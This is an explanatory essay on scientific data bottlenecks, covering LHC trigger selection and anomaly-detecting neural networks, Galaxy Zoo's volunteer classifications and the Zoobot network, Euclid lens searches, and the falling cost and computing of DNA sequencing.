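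Since 2022, LHCb has read out its entire detector for all 30 million crossings a second. Graphics processors partially reconstruct every event and keep about 1 million a second. A 30-petabyte disk buffer holds these while other programs calibrate the detector, so that the final software stage can reconstruct events as accurately as a later analysis would. That stage keeps about 100,000 events a second, or 1 in 300 crossings. CMS could not simply copy this design, because LHCb's events are about a tenth the size of CMS's and its readout cables sit outside the region where it measures particles.

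Unusually many of LHCb's collisions contain something its physicists want. Those producing charm quarks would fill the available bandwidth by themselves, so LHCb saves many events with only the particles relevant to a particular analysis. In 2024, the average event took 13.4 kilobytes in this reduced stream and 114.9 in the full one, and analysts could start work within two or three days of recording (*The LHCb Sprucing and Analysis Productions*, 2025). The upgraded experiment has since produced the first evidence of an extremely rare decay that physicists had sought for 42 years (Indaco, *Evidence of rarest particle decay after 42-year search*).

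### A selection that nobody can repeat

No later improvement in software or theory can recover an event that the trigger rejects. By contrast, physicists can rerun an analysis of stored data with better criteria, and scanners could re-examine film even decades later. Gligorov and Reković say that any real trigger selection will "necessarily and irreversibly distort or bias the data". Experiments measure the distortion by also storing some crossings at random, but these samples are much too small to contain many examples of a very rare process that the trigger misses.

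A trigger's selection also depends on what physicists expected to find when they wrote its conditions. Most triggers are designed for new particles that decay almost immediately, so that their products come from the collision point. Requiring every track to pass through the beam line saves computing time, since a program has far fewer combinations to try. But some theories, including models of dark matter, predict long-lived particles that travel a measurable distance before decaying. *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026) describes the standard methods as usually inadequate for these particles. CMS added many dedicated triggers for them before and during the run that began in 2022, but these can't recover anything that CMS discarded in earlier years.

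CMS has also started recording a small amount of information about every crossing. Level 1 bases its decision on rough estimates of jets, muons and energies, and a system called Level-1 scouting saves these estimates whatever the decision. CMS used data from August to December 2024 to look for heavy charged particles moving much slower than light. Such a particle would still be passing through the muon detectors when the next bunches collided, so an ordinary trigger, which treats each crossing separately, would almost certainly miss it. Physicists could find it by linking records from consecutive crossings. They saw no significant excess over the expected background.

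### How AXOL1TL and CICADA select unusual collisions

A trigger can also keep events because they are unusual. CMS does this with two neural networks in Level 1, AXOL1TL (Anomaly eXtraction Online Level-1 Trigger aLgorithm) and CICADA (Calorimeter Image Convolutional Anomaly Detection Algorithm). They are the first systems at the LHC to select collisions in real time by unsupervised anomaly detection, meaning that they were trained without examples of what to look for.

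Both come from a type of network called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the description of an event into a few numbers, and its decoder rebuilds an approximate version of the description from them. CMS trained the networks on randomly recorded crossings to minimize the difference between the original and rebuilt descriptions. Nearly all of these crossings contain common processes, so the networks learn to rebuild those well. They should do worse on an event unlike those in the training data, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score.

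Gandrakota (2024), in *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*, describes the inputs. CICADA's is a grid of 18 by 14 calorimeter regions, like a 252-pixel picture of where the energy went. If xᵢ is the energy in region i and x̂ᵢ the rebuilt value, the full autoencoder's score is the mean squared error:

score = (1/252) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

AXOL1TL works with objects that Level 1 has already identified: up to 10 jets, 4 electrons or photons and 4 muons, plus the missing momentum, which can indicate an invisible particle.

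A full autoencoder is too large and slow for Level 1, and CMS shrank the two in different ways. For AXOL1TL, it used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder describes each event by eight bell curves with means μᵢ and widths σᵢ. Training adds a penalty for each curve,

½ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1),

which is zero when the mean is 0 and the width is 1. The penalty keeps common events close to zero, and a large mean suggests an unusual one. CMS could therefore drop the decoder after training and use only the squared means:

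score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈².

For CICADA, CMS used knowledge distillation. The full autoencoder, or "teacher", scores many events, and a much smaller "student" network learns to predict those scores directly from the energy picture, without rebuilding it. Engineers also trained both networks to work with low-precision numbers and translated them into circuits on the chips. The resulting networks score an event in 50 to 80 nanoseconds. That is still two or three crossings, so the circuits have to start on new events before finishing the old ones.

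In 2024, the two networks selected more than four billion events, of which almost 740 million met no other Level 1 condition. The LHC produces 740 million crossings in about 25 seconds.

CMS has some evidence that the scores reflect real physics. In events that AXOL1TL selected, the combined masses of muon pairs show clear peaks at the known masses of the J/ψ and the Z boson. AXOL1TL more strongly favored the Z, which is rarer and heavier. Physicists already had triggers for both particles, though, so this is only a weak test of whether AXOL1TL would catch something unknown. The 740 million events are better evidence that it adds to the existing triggers, because they include events with too little energy to pass the ordinary thresholds.

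CMS acknowledges several limitations. The networks learned what is normal under particular conditions, so changes in the detector or in the number of simultaneous collisions can shift the scores. CMS has to monitor the networks, adjust their thresholds to control the trigger rate, and retrain them from time to time. The networks also give higher scores to busy events, with many particles, high total energy or a lot of missing momentum, which the ordinary trigger conditions typically collect already. An anomaly with little activity, such as one strange low-energy particle, would probably get a low score. The networks receive only Level 1 information, so they can't detect an odd track in the tracker.

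The main limitation is that these events have not yet led to any conclusions about new physics. A single strange collision proves nothing, because known quantum processes are random and occasionally produce strange results. Physicists need to compare many events with what they expect from known processes. *Anomaly Detection in the CMS Level 1 Trigger* (Bruhwiler, 2026), a conference abstract, lists a search for new physics in the AXOL1TL data only as a planned paper. ATLAS is at an earlier stage. Its first anomaly trigger, GELATO, accepts one event a second in hardware and one every ten seconds after the software stage. ATLAS hopes to raise these rates to 500 and 10 events a second, respectively (*Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation"*, 2026).

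### What the collisions have yielded

The LHC's most important discovery is the Higgs boson, which ATLAS and CMS found in 2012, almost half a century after theorists predicted it. The Higgs was the last missing particle of the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles and all the forces between them except gravity. Physicists had designed both detectors and their triggers with this search in mind, and selecting collisions based on expectations worked very well because the expectations were right.

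The LHC has found no other elementary particle since (Vami 2026, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*). Most searches look for something specific that a theory predicts, such as microscopic black holes produced in very energetic collisions. A recent search for these black holes found none (Adrien 2026, *Le LHC tente de produire des petits trous noirs*). For many theories, the results exclude new particles with masses up to several thousand GeV.

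Vami also describes the first CMS search to use machine learning without assuming a particular theory. Physicists looked for an unknown heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each producing a jet with an unusual internal structure. Five methods each gave every event an anomaly score. For each method, the physicists kept the most anomalous 1% of events and looked for a bump in the combined mass of the two jets.

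Three of the methods learn without labeled examples of a signal. They train a classifier to tell events in a narrow range of masses from a sample that should contain only background, such as events from neighboring masses. If the chosen range contains a new particle, the classifier can learn its features, but if there is no new particle, the samples are alike and the classifier learns only noise.

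CMS tested this on the top quark, discovered in 1995, by treating it as unknown. The classifier isolated it with a significance above ten standard deviations. Physicists could then check which measurements mattered most to the classifier and work out that the anomalous jets had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and split into three parts, all of which match the top quark. The test shows how physicists could begin to characterize a real anomaly, though it was easier than a real discovery would be because they already knew which particle had those properties.

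None of the five methods found anything new in the data from 2016 to 2018. The largest excess was 2.9σ, at a mass of 2,300 GeV. Chance alone would produce an excess this large at a given mass about once in 540 tries, and CMS looked at many masses with several methods, so one such excess is not surprising. Physicists normally require 5σ, which chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries, before they claim a discovery.

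The data to check this excess already exist. CMS reports that it recorded 92% of the 355 inverse femtobarns (a unit proportional to the number of collisions) it received between 2022 and 2026. Together with the 138 inverse femtobarns in the published search, that makes about 3.4 times as much data as the search used. Significance grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the excess should reach about 5.3σ if it comes from a real particle and shrink if it is a chance fluctuation.

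The main exception to the LHC's agreement with the Standard Model comes from B mesons, which contain a bottom quark. Torbet (2026), in *‘Very, very exciting!’*, reports that a rare type of B meson decay called a "penguin" does not match the theory's predictions. Discrepancies in related decays have interested physicists since 2015. An unknown heavy particle could influence such a decay without appearing in the detector. But an error in the measurement or theoretical calculation could also cause a discrepancy, and physicists have to rule out both before crediting it to new physics.

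### Two readings of the null results

One reading is that physicists have been looking in the wrong places. Vami asks whether they are searching for the wrong models, and also asks, "have we even thought of the right one". Dedicated searches can leave large gaps. The CMS search set limits on several types of jet, most of which had never had a dedicated search at those masses. Methods tuned to one signal can also make another harder to find. When CMS selected jets that split into two parts, it was less sensitive to a particle whose jets split into three than if it had ignored jet structure. The trigger may also have deleted the events that would have filled the gaps between searches.

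The other reading is that these collisions contain nothing new to find. The Standard Model would still be incomplete, because it doesn't explain dark matter, gravity or why the universe contains more matter than antimatter. The missing particles might be too heavy for the LHC to produce or interact too weakly to appear there. This reading is supported by the lack of any new particle so far, even though physicists have widened their searches to lower masses with scouting, to unusual jets with anomaly detection and to slow particles with Level-1 scouting.

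The second reading is more convincing for heavy particles that decay immediately into energetic jets, electrons or muons, because the triggers were built for them and many searches have covered them. It is much weaker for particles that are long-lived, slow or light. The Level-1 scouting search covered only five months and one kind of particle, and the events that only AXOL1TL and CICADA kept have not yet been searched. "Model-independent" searches also rely on assumptions. The CMS jet search required two energetic jets with a combined mass above 1,455 GeV, partly to ensure that the ordinary triggers would have caught every such event, and therefore could not find anything those triggers had discarded.

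If the triggers have been discarding new physics, selection is the bottleneck, and better Level 1 algorithms could lead to discoveries with the same accelerator. If the collisions contain nothing new, better selection or analysis will not produce discoveries, and progress depends on more data, a more powerful machine or a different kind of experiment. AI agents could help physicists search the recorded data more thoroughly, but they could not recover the discarded events.

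### The High-Luminosity LHC

The LHC stopped at the end of June 2026 after delivering nearly 550 inverse femtobarns since its first collisions, almost twice the original target (CERN Courier's *One last dance*, 2026). CERN is replacing 1.2 kilometers of the accelerator, and CMS expects collisions again in 2030. The upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, should eventually provide about ten times as much data. That would make searches for rare processes about three times as sensitive when known processes dominate the background, because sensitivity then grows with the square root of the amount of data.

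It will also make selection harder, because each crossing will produce up to 200 proton collisions. CMS is therefore rebuilding its trigger. Level 1 will have 12.5 microseconds instead of 4 for each decision and will pass up to 750,000 events a second. It will receive information from the outer tracker for the first time, so it can look for particles that decay away from the collision point. Gligorov and Reković list seven kinds of trigger that this makes possible, including several for long-lived particles. Together they would accept about 110,000 events a second, more than the old Level 1 was designed to pass in total.

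CMS plans to store about 7,500 events a second. Donato expects the average event to grow from 1.4 to 5.9 megabytes and calls the need for better compression very urgent. CMS also wants to extend Level-1 scouting, which would again record something about every crossing. Donato calculates that an output of 51 gigabytes a second would allow 1.7 kilobytes per crossing, about as much as a page of plain text.

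## Galaxy images sorted by volunteers and then by neural networks, 2000 to 2026

Survey telescopes keep their images, so astronomers can return to them at any time, whereas collider triggers permanently delete the data from most collisions. In the 2000s, the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) photographed nearly a million galaxies that astronomers wanted to sort by shape. They needed people to examine the images, so they asked the public for help. They later used the volunteers' classifications to train neural networks that could sort many more galaxies.

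### Why software could not sort the galaxies

Most large galaxies are either spirals, which are flat disks with arms, or ellipticals, which are smooth and rounded. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Fortson, Masters and colleagues (2011) call the reason for this a major mystery. A galaxy's shape reflects how its stars move and whether it has collided with other galaxies. To learn how shape depends on age, mass or surroundings, astronomers need to know the shapes of a large number of galaxies.

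Individual astronomers and small teams had always sorted galaxies by eye, a few thousand at a time. In 1995, researchers trying to train a neural network to do this asked six experts to label 830 galaxies. All six agreed on the detailed type of only 1% of them. The researchers concluded that a network could agree with an expert almost as well as two experts agreed with each other. But such networks used indirect measurements as well as shape, and their biases were hard to predict, so few astronomers adopted them.

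Sorting by color was quicker. Ellipticals are mostly red because old stars dominate their light, while spirals are mostly blue because they are still forming stars. This works for about 80% of galaxies, but it is useless for studying exceptions such as blue ellipticals, because it classifies every blue galaxy as a spiral.

Kevin Schawinski, a doctoral student at Oxford, wanted to find those exceptions and sorted about 50,000 SDSS galaxies by eye. Among the ellipticals in his sample, 18% showed signs of star formation, compared with 5% in an earlier sample that astronomers had selected by other criteria. The sorting took a week, and the University of Oxford's *Science for everyone* quotes Schawinski calling it "really hard work". The full set had 893,212 objects, so sorting it once at that pace would have taken him about 18 weeks. A single look also doesn't show how reliable a label is. Giving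 every object the 38 looks it eventually received would have taken him 13 years.

### The launch of Galaxy Zoo

Schawinski and Chris Lintott, another Oxford astronomer, knew of a project called Stardust@Home, in which about 20,000 volunteers searched images online for tracks of interstellar dust. They calculated that if a quarter as many people each classified one galaxy a day, a million galaxies could each be classified five times in three years. Their colleague Kate Land wanted to know whether spiral galaxies tend to rotate in a particular direction, and had planned to put a laptop in the physics department's canteen and ask other scientists to help. The two groups built a website together.

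Galaxy Zoo opened in July 2007, and traffic soon overwhelmed its servers. Within a day of launch, the site was receiving almost 70,000 classifications an hour, according to its own history. More than 150,000 people submitted more than 50 million classifications in the first year.

### From votes to a label

*Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes how volunteers classified galaxies online. New volunteers read a short tutorial and then had to classify more than 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly. The site then showed them one galaxy at a time with six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (such as one seen edge-on), merger, and "star or don't know". Each galaxy received about 38 votes on average.

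The team first discarded all votes from 36 users who had repeatedly voted on the same galaxies, and counted only everyone else's first vote on each galaxy. This removed about 4% of the data.

The next step was to give more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the others. Everyone started with a weight of 1. The team then calculated a new weight for each volunteer k:

wₖ = (1/Nₖ) × Σ hᵢ(j),

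where Nₖ is the number of galaxies the volunteer classified and hᵢ(j) is the weighted vote, on galaxy i, for the answer j that the volunteer gave. The new weights changed the vote totals, which changed the weights again, so the team repeated the calculation until the numbers settled. Weighting increased the number of galaxies with at least 80% agreement, from 184,743 to 208,437 for ellipticals and from 97,848 to 101,855 for spirals, but it hardly ever changed a label.

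Weighting cannot correct a mistake that most people make, and the largest one came from distance. A faraway spiral looks small and faint, its arms blur, and volunteers confidently call it an elliptical. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2010), in *Galaxy Zoo 1*, corrected for this by comparing each galaxy with nearby galaxies of similar size and luminosity. The correction is

C = log₁₀ [(ellipticals/spirals at this distance) / (ellipticals/spirals nearby)],

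and dividing a galaxy's own ratio of elliptical to spiral votes by 10 to the power C gives the corrected ratio.

One galaxy in the catalog, number 587727227300741210, received 18 votes. Eleven people called it elliptical, three saw an anticlockwise spiral and four chose "other spiral". The spiral share is therefore 7/18, or 39%. With so few votes, chance alone gives this share a standard error of

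√(0.39 × 0.61 / 18) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. A simple majority would make the galaxy an elliptical.

The catalog's figures imply that, for galaxies of this kind at this distance, the ratio of ellipticals to spirals looks about 6.2 times too high. This galaxy's raw ratio of elliptical to spiral votes is 11/7, or 1.57. Dividing that by 6.2 gives 0.25, or four spiral votes for every elliptical vote, so the corrected spiral share is 80%. Correcting the raw share plus and minus its 11-point error gives a range of roughly 70% to 86%. The catalog lists the galaxy as a spiral.

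The true uncertainty is larger, because the correction describes a group of similar galaxies and may not fit this one. Another galaxy in the same table had the same share of votes for elliptical, 61% of 59. It needed no correction, and the catalog lists it as uncertain.

The correction assumes that galaxies of a given size and luminosity come in the same mix of shapes throughout the survey. If the mix changed over cosmic time, the correction removes part of that change too. The correction also requires each galaxy's distance, which comes from its spectrum, and 12% of the galaxies had no spectrum.

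Astronomers who use the catalog have to choose how much agreement to require. The 2010 release shows what each choice costs:

| Share of the corrected vote required | Galaxies left without a label | Galaxies mislabeled because of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 19% |
| 60% | 33% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 3% |
| 95% | 88% | 0% |

### How good the votes were

Volunteers agreed well with experts on clear cases, where at least 80% of the weighted vote agreed. Schawinski's sample listed 10,868 of these galaxies as elliptical, and volunteers called 10,858 of them elliptical. Volunteers also called 1,676 galaxies elliptical that the sample had excluded. Many of these probably had a faint disk, which the instructions never mentioned. More than half of the galaxies that Schawinski had examined did not reach 80% agreement, so the comparison leaves out the harder ones.

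The first results on Land's question about rotation showed significantly more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones, which seemed to support the claim of a preferred direction in the universe. The team then added mirror images of some galaxies. A real excess would have become a clockwise excess in the mirror images, but volunteers favored anticlockwise in those too. Lintott and Land report in *Eyeballing the universe* that this bias fully explained the imbalance, though they could not tell whether it came from human perception or the position of the buttons. Averaging dozens of votes per galaxy removes individual slips but not a shared bias, which only a test like this can reveal.

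The bias study also made volunteers more cautious. They chose "spiral" about 3% less often while it was running, so the team had to compare mirrored images with ordinary ones classified in the same period.

### What volunteers found without being asked

Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was the first volunteer to ask the team about a strange glowing object next to the spiral galaxy IC 2497, though others had seen it before. The object became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch word for "object".

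To explain the object, astronomers made new observations with telescopes in the Canary Islands and California and found that it was gas whose atoms had lost many of their electrons. Something very energetic must have removed them, but neither the gas nor the galaxy contained an obvious source. Lintott and Land describe the team's explanation as a light echo, in which matter falling into the galaxy's central black hole had once shone brightly and then faded, while the gas still glowed from light that had left the galaxy more than 40,000 years earlier. A 2009 article proposed this with a question mark in its title. After more observations, a 2010 article had the firmer title "The Sudden Death of the Nearest Quasar" (a quasar is an extremely bright galactic center powered by matter falling into a black hole).

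Volunteers on the project's forum began collecting small, round, green galaxies known as green peas. Each galaxy's page linked to its SDSS data, and the volunteers noticed that the peas' spectra all had an unusually strong line from oxygen. They taught each other what to look for, searched the scientific literature for explanations and eventually found more than 250 peas. After several months Carie Cardamone, a graduate student at Yale, joined them and completed the analysis. The peas are rare dwarf galaxies that form stars extremely fast.

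SDSS had already taken the peas' spectra, so the volunteers could go well beyond classifying them without any telescope time. Explaining the Voorwerp required observations with other instruments. In both cases, people noticed objects that fit none of the available categories, whereas a program with six possible answers would have assigned one of them.

### How the votes trained Zoobot

Lintott and others opened the Zooniverse, a website for similar volunteer projects, in December 2009. Galaxy Zoo moved on to more detailed questions, such as how many arms a spiral has and whether a bar of stars crosses its center. Willett, Lintott and colleagues released more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies in *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013).

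These votes also supplied the large set of labeled images that earlier neural networks had lacked. Zoobot, the program that grew out of this work, predicts from the image alone how volunteers would vote. For a question with two answers, it produces two numbers, a and b. The predicted share for the first answer is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means a more confident prediction. For example, values of 6 and 4 give a predicted share of 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, while 60 and 40 give the same share with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

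The team also used a network to decide which galaxies people should see. Galaxy Zoo's *Happy Birthday (& a belated announcement)* describes an "Enhanced" option in which the network learned from the day's votes each night and then picked the galaxies for which human votes would improve it most. It made several predictions for each image, with different parts of the network switched off at random. If each prediction was confident but they contradicted one another, a few human votes would improve the network a lot. If they all predicted an even split, the image was probably ambiguous, and people would be divided over it too. Together, the volunteers and the network produced detailed classifications of 314,000 galaxies from a newer and deeper survey.

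### Euclid's 100 million galaxies

Euclid, a European space telescope launched in July 2023, is mapping a third of the sky. It should eventually show detailed shapes for about 100 million galaxies, while all Galaxy Zoo projects together had covered at most 2 million in 15 years. At 38 votes each, 100 million galaxies would need 3.8 billion votes, which would take 76 years to collect at the pace of Galaxy Zoo's first year.

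Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, used volunteers to train Zoobot, a neural network that then classified the galaxies. Zoobot had already learned from 820,000 images from earlier surveys, with more than 100 million votes, according to a companion 2025 article with the same main title. The team kept this network fixed and trained only a new final layer, which converts the features the network detects into answers about Euclid images.

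The new layer needed far fewer training examples than a whole network would. A one-month campaign in August 2024 supplied 1.56 million annotations, and the total later reached 2.9 million from 9,976 volunteers. Most galaxies received only five votes per question instead of the usual 40 or so. This made each label less reliable but let the network learn from many more galaxies. For testing, 25 volunteers examined each of 3,500 galaxies.

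On galaxies where more than 80% of volunteers agreed, Zoobot matched them over 99% of the time for 7 of 13 questions and at least 95% of the time for the rest. Its results on all galaxies were more mixed, partly because the test labels were uncertain. If 55% of people would call a galaxy "featured", a group of 25 will still produce a majority for another answer about 30% of the time, and even a perfect network would then be marked wrong. A fairer test is how closely Zoobot predicts the share of votes for each answer. Its predictions were typically within 10 percentage points, with an error of 4 points for whether a disk is edge-on and 17 points for whether a spiral has two arms.

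These figures measure agreement with volunteers, so Zoobot reproduces the volunteers' mistakes. The Euclid catalog describes only what is visible in each image, without correcting for distance. Nearly half of its 380,111 galaxies are smaller and fainter than any that volunteers saw. Walmsley and colleagues checked some of these by eye and thought Zoobot did similarly well, but they make no claim about its accuracy on them.

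Earlier Galaxy Zoo catalogs appeared 3.5 to 5 years after the telescope data, while this one took weeks. Zoobot now runs as part of Euclid's image processing.

### What people still do in 2026

Euclid's first major data release, on November 12, 2026, covered 14% of the planned survey and about 900 million galaxies. It included a search for strong gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. These lenses help astronomers measure dark matter but are rare and hard to recognize.

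Scott (2026), in *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration*, reports that simple criteria narrowed the lens search from 900 million sources to 68 million. Scores from five machine-learning models and the judgments of about 7,000 volunteers and 67 experts then produced 15,072 high-confidence candidates, more than all previous catalogs combined. The volunteers made over 4 million classifications, according to Euclid UK's *UK astronomers help Euclid capture our sharpest ever panoramas of the Universe*. Classifying each of the 68 million sources just once would have required about 17 times as many.

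Other projects now give volunteers small sets of unusual galaxies. Overlap Zoo, introduced in September 2026, asks them to check about 4,200 candidate pairs in which one galaxy lies in front of another (Roberts, 2026, *Announcing the Overlap Zoo project!*). Another project, announced in October, has them draw the faint shells around 1,000 galaxies (Sanderson, 2026, *Show Off Your Art Skills in Galaxy Zoo*). The shells preserve evidence of past collisions.

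By June 2025, about a third of Zooniverse projects used machine learning, and volunteers' reactions varied, according to Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025). Zooniverse consulted volunteers and outside experts for a year and then published its first rules on machine learning. Burgess and Blickhan present these rules in *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (2026). Volunteers' goodwill matters to the science, since they most often say they take part in Galaxy Zoo to contribute to real research.

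### Gravity Spy and Foldit

Gravity Spy, a Zooniverse project that began in 2016, works with data from LIGO, the American detectors that measure gravitational waves. LIGO also records "glitches", short bursts of noise from the equipment or its surroundings that can hide or imitate a real signal. Volunteers sort pictures of the glitches by shape, and a neural network learns from their labels. As in Galaxy Zoo, volunteers have noticed types that were not on the project's list. To get rid of a type of glitch, LIGO's staff still have to find its cause in or around the detector and fix it.

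In Foldit, a computer game from the University of Washington, players fold a protein on screen and score points for shapes with low energy, which are more likely to be correct. Other methods had failed for more than a decade to determine the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus. Researchers had X-ray measurements of the enzyme but lacked a good enough guess at its shape. In 2011, Foldit players produced models that the researchers could test immediately against those measurements, and one allowed them to work out the structure within weeks. Programs such as AlphaFold can now make many such predictions without players.

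### Which stage the volunteers relieved

Volunteers removed the classification bottleneck for SDSS. By the end of November 2007, less than five months after the launch, an average of about 40 people had looked at each galaxy. Turning their votes into a reliable catalog took longer. The team had to measure the biases, work out the correction for distance and decide how astronomers should use the votes before releasing the full data publicly in July 2010.

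The catalog led most directly to findings about large populations of galaxies, because SDSS had already measured their colors, brightnesses and, in most cases, distances. Astronomers could study large numbers of red spirals and blue ellipticals, and they found evidence that galaxies turn from blue to red faster than they change from spiral to elliptical. More than 650 publications mention Galaxy Zoo in their abstracts. The catalog's use is close to Gustafson's case, in which one large piece of work serves many questions and the slow steps do not grow with it.

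Volunteers did much less for follow-up. Their discoveries added to the demand for telescope time, which the team had to apply for on instruments including the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers helped explain discoveries when the necessary measurements were already public, as with the peas, but astronomers did most of that work. Walmsley and colleagues expect future progress on galaxy shapes to come less from networks that label galaxies more accurately than from combining networks with simulations and statistics, and from broader ideas of what a model can learn.

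James Nightingale of Newcastle University, who developed the software that analyzes Euclid's lenses, had 50 lenses to work with in 2012 and now has to analyze that many every hour to keep up. Software can fit a model to each image, but astronomers usually confirm a lens by taking spectra that show the arcs come from a more distant galaxy. With 15,072 candidates already, and more than 100,000 expected from the full survey, they will have to choose which ones to observe. The lenses will still be there in ten years, whereas many of the objects in Rubin's alerts fade within weeks.

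## DNA sequencing that grew faster than computing, 2001 to 2026

The raw output of a DNA sequencer is hundreds of millions of short pieces of text in random order. Unlike a galaxy image, which can be classified as soon as it appears on a screen, this output is useless until a computer has worked out where each piece belongs. After sequencing suddenly became much cheaper in 2008, some scientists expected this computing, and the storage it requires, to become the bottleneck in genomics.

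### Why sequencers read DNA in fragments

Current methods cannot read a chromosome from end to end. As NHGRI explains, laboratories break the DNA into small pieces, and the sequencer works out the order of the bases in each piece separately. The result from one piece is called a "read".

Modern machines are fast because they read a huge number of pieces at once. The laboratory makes many copies of each piece to make its signal bright enough to detect, and fixes them to a surface as a tiny spot. The machine then washes bases over the surface, and a camera records which spots have taken one up. After a few hundred rounds, the machine has a read for every spot. The UG200, made by the American company Ultima Genomics, uses a spinning silicon wafer and supplies one of the four bases at a time. One wafer yields up to 20 billion reads of about 300 bases, or 6 trillion bases, in less than a day,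 according to *UG 100 Sequencing*, a page from the University of Minnesota Genomics Center. Machines from Illumina, the largest manufacturer, typically produce reads of up to 150 bases.

A read carries no label showing where in the genome it came from. Assembly programs look for reads whose ends overlap and join them into longer stretches, which is necessary for a species that nobody has sequenced before. Alignment programs compare each read with an existing reference sequence to find where it fits. Alignment is much easier and is the usual method for human genomes.

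Short reads are usually long enough to match to a single place in the genome. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible strings of 16 bases, more than the 3 billion positions in the genome. If the bases were random, a string much longer than 16 would rarely occur twice. But large parts of the genome are repeats, and a 150-base read from inside a long repeat may fit equally well in many places.

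### The fall in cost

NHGRI estimates that the first human genome sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The often quoted figure of $2.7 billion is the total US funding for the Human Genome Project, which also paid for technology development, work on other species and research on ethics.

Since 2001, NHGRI has tracked sequencing costs at the centers it funds. The table compares these figures with what a genome would have cost if the price had halved every two years. That rate matches Moore's law, the long-term trend for computing power to double every two years. Some of the NHGRI figures are republished in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* and *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*.

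| Date | Cost per human genome | Cost at the pace of Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | $95 million |
| 2006 | $14 million | $17 million |
| January 2008 | $3 million | $11 million |
| Late 2015 | under $1,500 | $720,000 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $74,000 |

For the first few years, sequencing costs fell at a rate fairly close to Moore's law. NHGRI dates the start of the faster decline to January 2008, when its centers switched from the older Sanger method to machines that read shorter pieces of DNA in far greater numbers. Within that year, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $3 million to about $750,000.

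Sequencing far outpaced computing, but only for about eight years. Between late 2015 and May 2022, the cost of sequencing fell less than threefold; at the rate of Moore's law, it would have fallen almost tenfold. The manufacturer Illumina (2025) gives a price of $1,000 for 2015 and about $200 for August 2025, a fivefold fall in a decade in which computing power should have grown 32-fold.

In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome. According to UMGC, that figure covers only the chemicals for sequencing. UMGC charges outside customers at least $3,688 for a full wafer of 10 to 12 billion reads. *Ultima UG100 WGS* reports that UMGC put 24 human samples on each wafer for one project in 2025. At that loading, sequencing would cost about $154 per genome, not including DNA preparation. Human Longevity (2026), which sells to the public, charges $599.

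Large laboratories do not immediately get the lowest advertised prices. Ultima announced a $100 genome in 2022, but Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Genomics gets faster, cheaper, and more accurate* (2024) still put the institute's cost at around $500, the same as two years earlier. NHGRI's figures leave out the cost of alignment and of identifying and interpreting variants.

### One genome, from reads to variants

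A machine that sequences one person's DNA in reads of 150 bases has to produce 600 million reads, or 90 billion bases, to cover 3 billion positions 30 times on average. The standard text format uses one character for each base and another for its quality score, which indicates how likely the base is to be wrong. The raw file is therefore about 180 gigabytes.

Thirty-fold coverage helps compensate for sequencing errors. NHGRI's minimum standard for a good base allows a 1% chance of error. At that rate, 900 million of the 90 billion bases read would be wrong, and a single read could not show whether an unusual base was real.

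People also inherit two copies of nearly every chromosome, and each read comes from one copy or the other at random. If the copies differ at some position, the chance that all n reads there come from the same copy, hiding the difference, is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

With six reads, this is 1 in 32. With 30 reads, it is about 1 in 540 million.

After alignment, a second program compares the stacked reads with the reference at each position in the genome, a step called variant calling. If the reference has an A and the 30 reads show 16 A's and 14 G's, the person almost certainly inherited an A from one parent and a G from the other. If only one read shows a G, it is probably an error. Five G's would be harder to judge, especially near a repeat, where the aligner may have put some reads in the wrong place. UMGC uses Google's DeepVariant, a neural network trained to tell variants from errors using genomes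 whose variants scientists already knew.

Each line of the final file gives a position, the base in the reference, the base or bases found instead, a measure of confidence, and whether the change is on one copy or both. Any two people's genomes differ at roughly one position in a thousand, so the file has several million lines. Three million lines of 100 characters would take 300 megabytes, 1/600 the size of the raw file.

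### The index that made alignment fast

A program could align a read by comparing it with every position in the reference. For 600 million reads and 3 billion positions, this would take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ comparisons, or 57 years at a billion per second.

A much faster method came from data compression. In 1994, Michael Burrows and David Wheeler published a way to rearrange text so that it compresses well. Other computer scientists later found that the rearranged text could also serve as an index, and in 2009 the alignment programs Bowtie and BWA used such indexes for genomes.

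The method works the same way on a text as short as GATTACA. Add the end marker #, then write out every rotation of the text, each time moving the first letter to the end. Sort the rotations alphabetically, with # before A:

| Row | Sorted rotation | Last letter | Starting position in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | #GATTACA | A | 8 |
| 2 | A#GATTAC | C | 7 |
| 3 | ACA#GATT | T | 5 |
| 4 | ATTACA#G | G | 2 |
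| 5 | CA#GATTA | A | 6 |
| 6 | GATTACA# | # | 1 |
| 7 | TACA#GAT | T | 4 |
| 8 | TTACA#GA | A | 3 |

The column of last letters, ACTGA#TA, is the Burrows-Wheeler transform of the text. Each row is a rotation of the text, so its last letter comes just before its first letter in the original.

The program searches for the read TTA backward, starting from its last letter, A. Rows 2 to 4 begin with A, and only row 3 of these ends in T, so TA occurs once in the text. The T's appear in the same order in the first and last columns because the letters that follow them determine the order in both. The T at the end of row 3 is the first T in the last column, so it is the same T that begins row 7. Row 7 ends in the second T in the last column, which begins row 8, where the program finds TTA. The match starts at position 3.

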